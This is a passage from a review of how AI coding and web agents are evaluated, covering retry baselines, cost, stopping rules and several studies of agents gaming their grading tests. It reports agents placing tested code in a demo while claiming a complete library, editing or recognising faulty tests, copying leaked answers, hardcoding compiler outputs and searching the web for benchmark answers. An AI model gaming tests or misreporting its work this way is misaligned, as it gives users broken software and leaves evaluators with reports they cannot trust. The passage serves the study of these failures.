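With 30 samples, SLINVIT led Try Again by 13 points on SQL and 4 on Bash. Its lead over ReAct on Bash was 33 points, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on the baseline.

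A higher limit barely helped ReAct, whose agent can end an episode long before reaching it. Try Again gained almost 16 points on Bash because its agent continues until it succeeds or reaches the limit. Two methods with the same limit can therefore make different numbers of attempts. The exact numbers also need some caution, because Try Again's 34.7% with ten samples is well below the 46.5% that the same paper lists for it elsewhere. The higher figure is also Yang and colleagues' score with ten turns.

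The same search can be realistic on other tasks. For ALFWorld, a language model wrote short Python functions that count how many of a task's conditions the current state meets, and a person reviewed them once. A user could write these functions too, because they come from the task description. But a database user who doesn't know the answer has no equivalent of InterCode's reward.

### Cost and simple retries

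Even when two agents receive the same feedback, one may have made more attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues compared the scores and costs of coding agents on HumanEval. Their retry program, which ran GPT-4 with slightly more randomness on each attempt, scored 93.2% for $2.45. LATS, an agent that searches through alternative solutions, scored 88.0% for $134.50.

Two other published agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than the retry program. None of the papers that introduced these agents reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with such retries on HumanEval. They concluded that researchers couldn't yet tell whether reflection and debugging improved the results or the agents had benefited mainly from extra attempts.

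They recommend controlling for cost even if the reader only cares about finding better designs, because repeated attempts can raise accuracy without any new idea. They cite an earlier experiment in which the accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection or debugging might be more useful on longer tasks than on HumanEval's short problems. The prices are from 2024, but the cost ratio between the methods is less sensitive to price changes because most of each method's cost came from GPT-4.

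### A benchmark with equal numbers of trials

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn from failed attempts. It tests whether written notes such as Reflexion's help by comparing them with a plain retry, in which the agent starts again with no memory of earlier attempts.

Each method gets at most six complete trials at a task, and the harness resets the task before each trial. All methods share the same first trial, so none gains an advantage from a lucky start. If that trial fails, each method updates its notes in its own way and continues with the same limits. The harness stops each method at its first success.

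The tests covered six combinations of model and benchmark, with three models each run on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflexion beat the plain retry in four combinations and lost in two. Of two other methods that keep a running set of advice, one beat the plain retry in five combinations and the other in two. On WebShop, Reflexion raised the success rate from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano but lowered it from 50% to 46% with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

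The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MiniWoB show why plain retries are an important baseline. The model solved 75.5% of the tasks on the first trial and 88.9% within six trials using Reflexion, a gain of 13.4 points. Plain retries reached 87.3%, so Reflexion's notes added only 1.6 points.

Bai and colleagues also repeated Reflexion's experiment on HotPotQA questions, using GPT-4o-mini. In the original experiment, retrying without reflections solved no new questions. In the repeat, it raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five trials, while retrying with reflections reached 49%. The value of reflection evidently depends on the model and setup.

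The benchmark counts an unsolved task as seven trials, so a method can't lower its average trial count by giving up early. Even this average mostly reflects how many tasks a method solves. On WebShop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers' own method, VEX², used 0.65 fewer trials on average than plain retries. Of that reduction, 0.64 came from differences in which tasks the methods solved, and 0.01 from solving the same tasks sooner.

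VRL-Bench is still an oracle setting, because the harness allows another trial only after it marks the previous one as failed. Every method gets the same help, so the benchmark can show which one learns best from a known failure. The scores don't predict how often an agent would succeed if it had to judge its own attempts.

### A common harness

Comparisons can also be unequal because prompts and tools differ. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks through one harness, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier evaluations had tested at least four of these models with the same scaffold, meaning the same prompts, tools and control program, on only two of the nine benchmarks.

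The leaderboard reports cost beside accuracy, which can change a user's choice of model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results no longer describe the best available agents.

The researchers also used a language model to help inspect the logs on four benchmarks, and found two problems that success rates alone would not have revealed. Some agents searched the web for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task. One scaffold for a customer service benchmark had leaked data to the agent, so the researchers excluded its results after paying for the runs.

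An instruction about when to answer can affect an agent's decision to stop, and therefore its score, without changing what it is able to find. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but refused to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. The instruction was meant to prevent unfounded answers, but it also lowered the accuracy of some models.

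Scaffolds run in the same harness can still have different stopping rules, because each has its own control program. Comparing models within one scaffold avoids this problem. To compare two scaffolds, readers need to know how each one ends a run and whether it uses feedback from the grader.

### What an evaluation should report

Readers can interpret a score much more easily if the evaluator states the following:

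- what can end a run, and how many runs ended in each way, including those that reached a limit
- all the feedback the agent received before its final submission, and whether any of it came from the grader
- the limits on turns, time, attempts and cost, and how the score treats a run that reaches one
- the exact model version, prompt, tools and set of tasks, for copied baselines as well as new results
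- the number of turns and the error rate for solved and unsolved episodes separately, and whether submissions count as turns
- the total cost, including failed attempts and any commands tried during a search
- the result of a simple retry with the same feedback and a similar budget, if the method makes several attempts.

A table that includes scores from both stopping rules should have a column showing which rule each score used. An asterisk is enough if its note explains the oracle, as in Wu and colleagues' appendix.

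The most useful addition is to grade every turn after the run, as Cim and colleagues did on SWE-bench. If an agent's work first becomes correct on turn 3, but the agent breaks it on turn 5 and submits on turn 6, the episode counts towards reached success but not submitted success. The same record shows that oracle stopping would have ended the episode after three turns, and how many of the commands in those three turns failed.

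Grading every turn takes little extra work on InterCode's SQL tasks. The commands don't need to change the database, and the reward depends only on the latest output, so an evaluator could grade complete saved logs without running the agent again. For Bash or a software project, the harness also has to save the files, since the grader checks them. It can skip grading turns where neither the output nor the files changed.

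The evaluator also has to define what counts as the agent's work at each turn. On InterCode, if the agent finds the right answer and then runs a check, the check's output replaces the answer as the latest output. The grader would mark that turn as wrong, although the agent could repeat the earlier query before submitting. Counting such cases separately would show how often the agent lost a correct solution and how often it had only displayed a different output.

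Silent grading can't show what an agent would have done after submitting, so measuring the full effect of oracle stopping still requires a second set of runs with the same prompt and tasks.

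## What agents build when they can run the grading tests

Oracle stopping affects only the length of a run, but oracle feedback can also affect what the agent builds. In one experiment, two commercial coding agents had to write a software library and could run the grading tests as often as they liked. They passed nearly all the tests, but in seven of twelve runs they put at least some of the tested behaviour in a demonstration page instead of the library.

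### A library and its demo

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, as a library whose parts programmers could use in their own applications. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and uses React, a framework for building web pages. The new version had to use Angular, another framework. The instructions called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out monolithic demos. The agents could read the original code, which served as the specification.

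The grader consists of 222 tests that open the table in a browser and check, for example, what happens when a user clicks a column header. The original table passes all of them. A library shows nothing in a browser by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small application that displays the table. The demo should call the library's code for sorting or selecting rows, as a customer's application would. But a demo with its own sorting code can also pass the tests.

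Each model attempted the task three times under each of three conditions:

- **No access.** The agent could not run the tests. Its instructions were to check its work against the original.
- **Access with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, but not the test code. The instructions described the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Access without the warning.** The agent had the same tests, but the instructions left out the warning and some advice on how to work. They told the agent to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

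The agent decided when to stop in all 18 runs, so the conditions with access to the grading tests combined oracle feedback with self-determined stopping. The table gives the number of tests passed in each run.

| Model | No access | Access with a warning | Access without the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |

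Eleven of the twelve runs with access to the grading tests scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 opened the test program's help text but never ran the tests. It stopped after about nine minutes with a library and no demo, and scored 161, similar to the runs without access.

The agents that could run the grading tests also worked much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them, and it ran them 35 to 114 times.

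### Whether the library did the work

Ma and colleagues checked whether the library contained the code needed for each of four features (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) and whether the demo used it. Sometimes the library had a complete version of a feature, but the demo contained its own copy and never called the library's. In other cases, the feature existed only in the demo.

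The researchers confirmed the results by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one Claude run, 12 of the 29 resizing tests then failed, which showed that the demo relied on the library. In a GPT run that had also scored 222, all 29 still passed. The researchers disabled the library code for all 12 features they had classified as unused, and no test result changed.

| Model and condition | Runs with unused or missing library code | Features unused | Features missing |
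|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with a warning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude, without the warning | 2 of 3 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| GPT, with a warning | 2 of 3 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT, without the warning | 3 of 3 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The problem appeared in two of six Claude runs and in all five GPT runs that used the tests. It did not appear in the sixth GPT run, which never used them.

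In the most extreme case, GPT wrote the whole table in a single file of 1,758 lines and produced no library. It passed 221 tests, and its final message said it had delivered "standalone table primitives". Unused library code is harder to notice than missing code because the library looks complete, but a programmer who installed it would be relying on code that the tests had never run.

Claude's work also changed in runs where its library did supply the tested behaviour. All three of its runs without access to the grading tests included unit tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package, but none of its six runs with access included either. Claude often chose different build tools in the runs with access, which may partly explain the missing package file.

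### Whether this is cheating

Ma and colleagues call this "building to the test" rather than cheating. The agents reproduced the tested behaviour but put it in the wrong place. The tests were sound, the agents couldn't read the test code, and a correct library with a proper demo would have passed every test.

They leave open whether the agents were deliberately working towards the tests. In one GPT run, the agent stated a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was. However, its final message described a complete library, so it may not have noticed what was missing.

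NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating more broadly in its guidance on AI evaluations. A solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. The table that scored 221 without a library would count under this definition. It also broke an explicit instruction, since the task ruled out monolithic demos.

### How much the experiment can show

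The experiment covers one task and two agents, with three runs of each agent per condition. This is enough to show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is or whether the warning helped Claude. A difference between none of three runs and two of three could easily be chance. The instructions also differed in other ways, so even a larger difference would not isolate the warning's effect.

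The comparison with the runs without access has a more serious weakness. Ma and colleagues report that none of those six runs came with a demo, so they wrote one for each library to score it. They designed these demos to call the library, so the check could hardly have found unused code. It could have found missing code, and one Claude library did lack arrow-key navigation, although the published results list no problem for that run. The evidence that access caused the problem is therefore weaker than it appears from the counts, which were seven of twelve runs with access and none of six without.

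The researchers' demos also affected the scores. An early version of one demo supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and removing it lowered a GPT score from 170 to 148. After checking all six demos, the researchers estimated that the remaining errors affected at most eight tests per run. The highest-scoring run without access to the tests passed 32 fewer than the lowest-scoring run that used them, so these errors can't explain the gap.

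The agents with access to the tests also received ready-made example pages for the original table, so the tests may not account for the whole gain. A better experiment would ask every agent for both a library and a demo, give them all the same examples, and vary only access to the tests.

### What the agents tested on their own

Withholding the tests didn't produce a finished library either. The agents without access wrote unit tests, which check pieces of code separately, but these didn't cover clicking, dragging or keyboard use in the table. Between 33 and 74 of the browser tests failed in each run. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough. That run scored 189, the highest of the six.

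Agents' own tests were just as poor at predicting hidden-test results in *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agents' own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

The tests in Ma and colleagues' experiment were correct, whereas *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what agents do when tests are wrong. It altered tests from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, so that they contradicted the written task. The instructions told agents to follow the written task and report faulty tests. An agent could pass only by violating the task, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

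Hiding the tests reduced such passes to almost zero, as expected, since agents couldn't see the faulty requirement. It also lowered the success rate on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the success rate and prevented the most common exploit by Claude models, but other exploits remained possible.

When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their rate of exploitation on the impossible tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%. Some of the gain on ordinary tasks may not reflect better work, because Zhong and colleagues found agents exploiting the tests there too.

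Agents exploited the tests less when they could stop and ask for human help. With this option, GPT-5's exploitation rate on one set of altered SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. A harness that keeps an agent working until the tests pass can therefore lead to more exploits, especially if the tests are wrong. Both models date from 2025, so current models may have different rates.

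Clear instructions can also help. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked to improve machine-learning programs while a simulated user repeatedly asked for a higher score. The agents' files included the correct answers for the scored examples, and in 403 of 1,326 runs the agent exploited these answers, usually by copying them or training on them. In a separate experiment, explicitly telling agents not to exploit the answers reduced the share of runs in which they did so from 100% to 8.3%. Ma and colleagues gave a vaguer warning, which may be why both GPT runs that used the tests despite the warning still left library code unused.

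### Evidence from larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger projects, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones.

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables and group rows, but not in a single query, because the two features didn't share the information they needed. Failures of this kind were much more common than deliberate exploits. In one extreme exploit, an agent that had to write a compiler instead stored the expected results of the visible test programs in a table of 2,900 lines. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run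 was a real compiler and passed 43% of the hidden tests, but the search program chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

More thorough visible tests didn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden scores. When the agents could also run tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", but some of it probably reflects ordinary mistakes on harder tests. Every run included visible tests, so the study can't show how much access to them changed the agents' work.

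*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tested three systems that repeatedly rewrite a program to filter noise from signals, each with and without access to the grader's code, including its test cases. Access raised the average benchmark score from 0.70 to 0.80, but the average gain on new kinds of signals and noise was only 0.009. On these new kinds, one system gained 0.066, while the other two did slightly worse with access than without it. Each system had only three runs per setting, so the differences between systems are uncertain.

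### When feedback did no visible harm

Code that an agent writes with access to visible tests can also pass hidden ones. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, five times each. It could revise its code using a few visible tests and tests it wrote itself, and the code passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Each service had ten precisely written requirements, which left less room for error than a large project would.

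The model's own tests were less thorough than its code. Sion and April ran these tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults, and the tests caught 85% of the faults on average. Tests written by the same model in a fresh session, without the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95%. An agent can therefore write correct code and still leave a user with tests that miss some later mistakes.

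Feedback that doesn't come from the grader can also change the code agents write. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a report after each change, listing functions with too many possible paths through them. The reports clearly reduced the share of the code's complexity found in its most complicated functions for all four models on two of the three benchmarks. They had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the code passed.

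Part of this improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones, which lowers the measure even if the program as a whole is no simpler. On one benchmark, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were called only once back into their callers. For three of the models, only 8 to 18% of the improvement remained. But the total number of branches had fallen by 14 to 21%, so the agents had also simplified some of the code.
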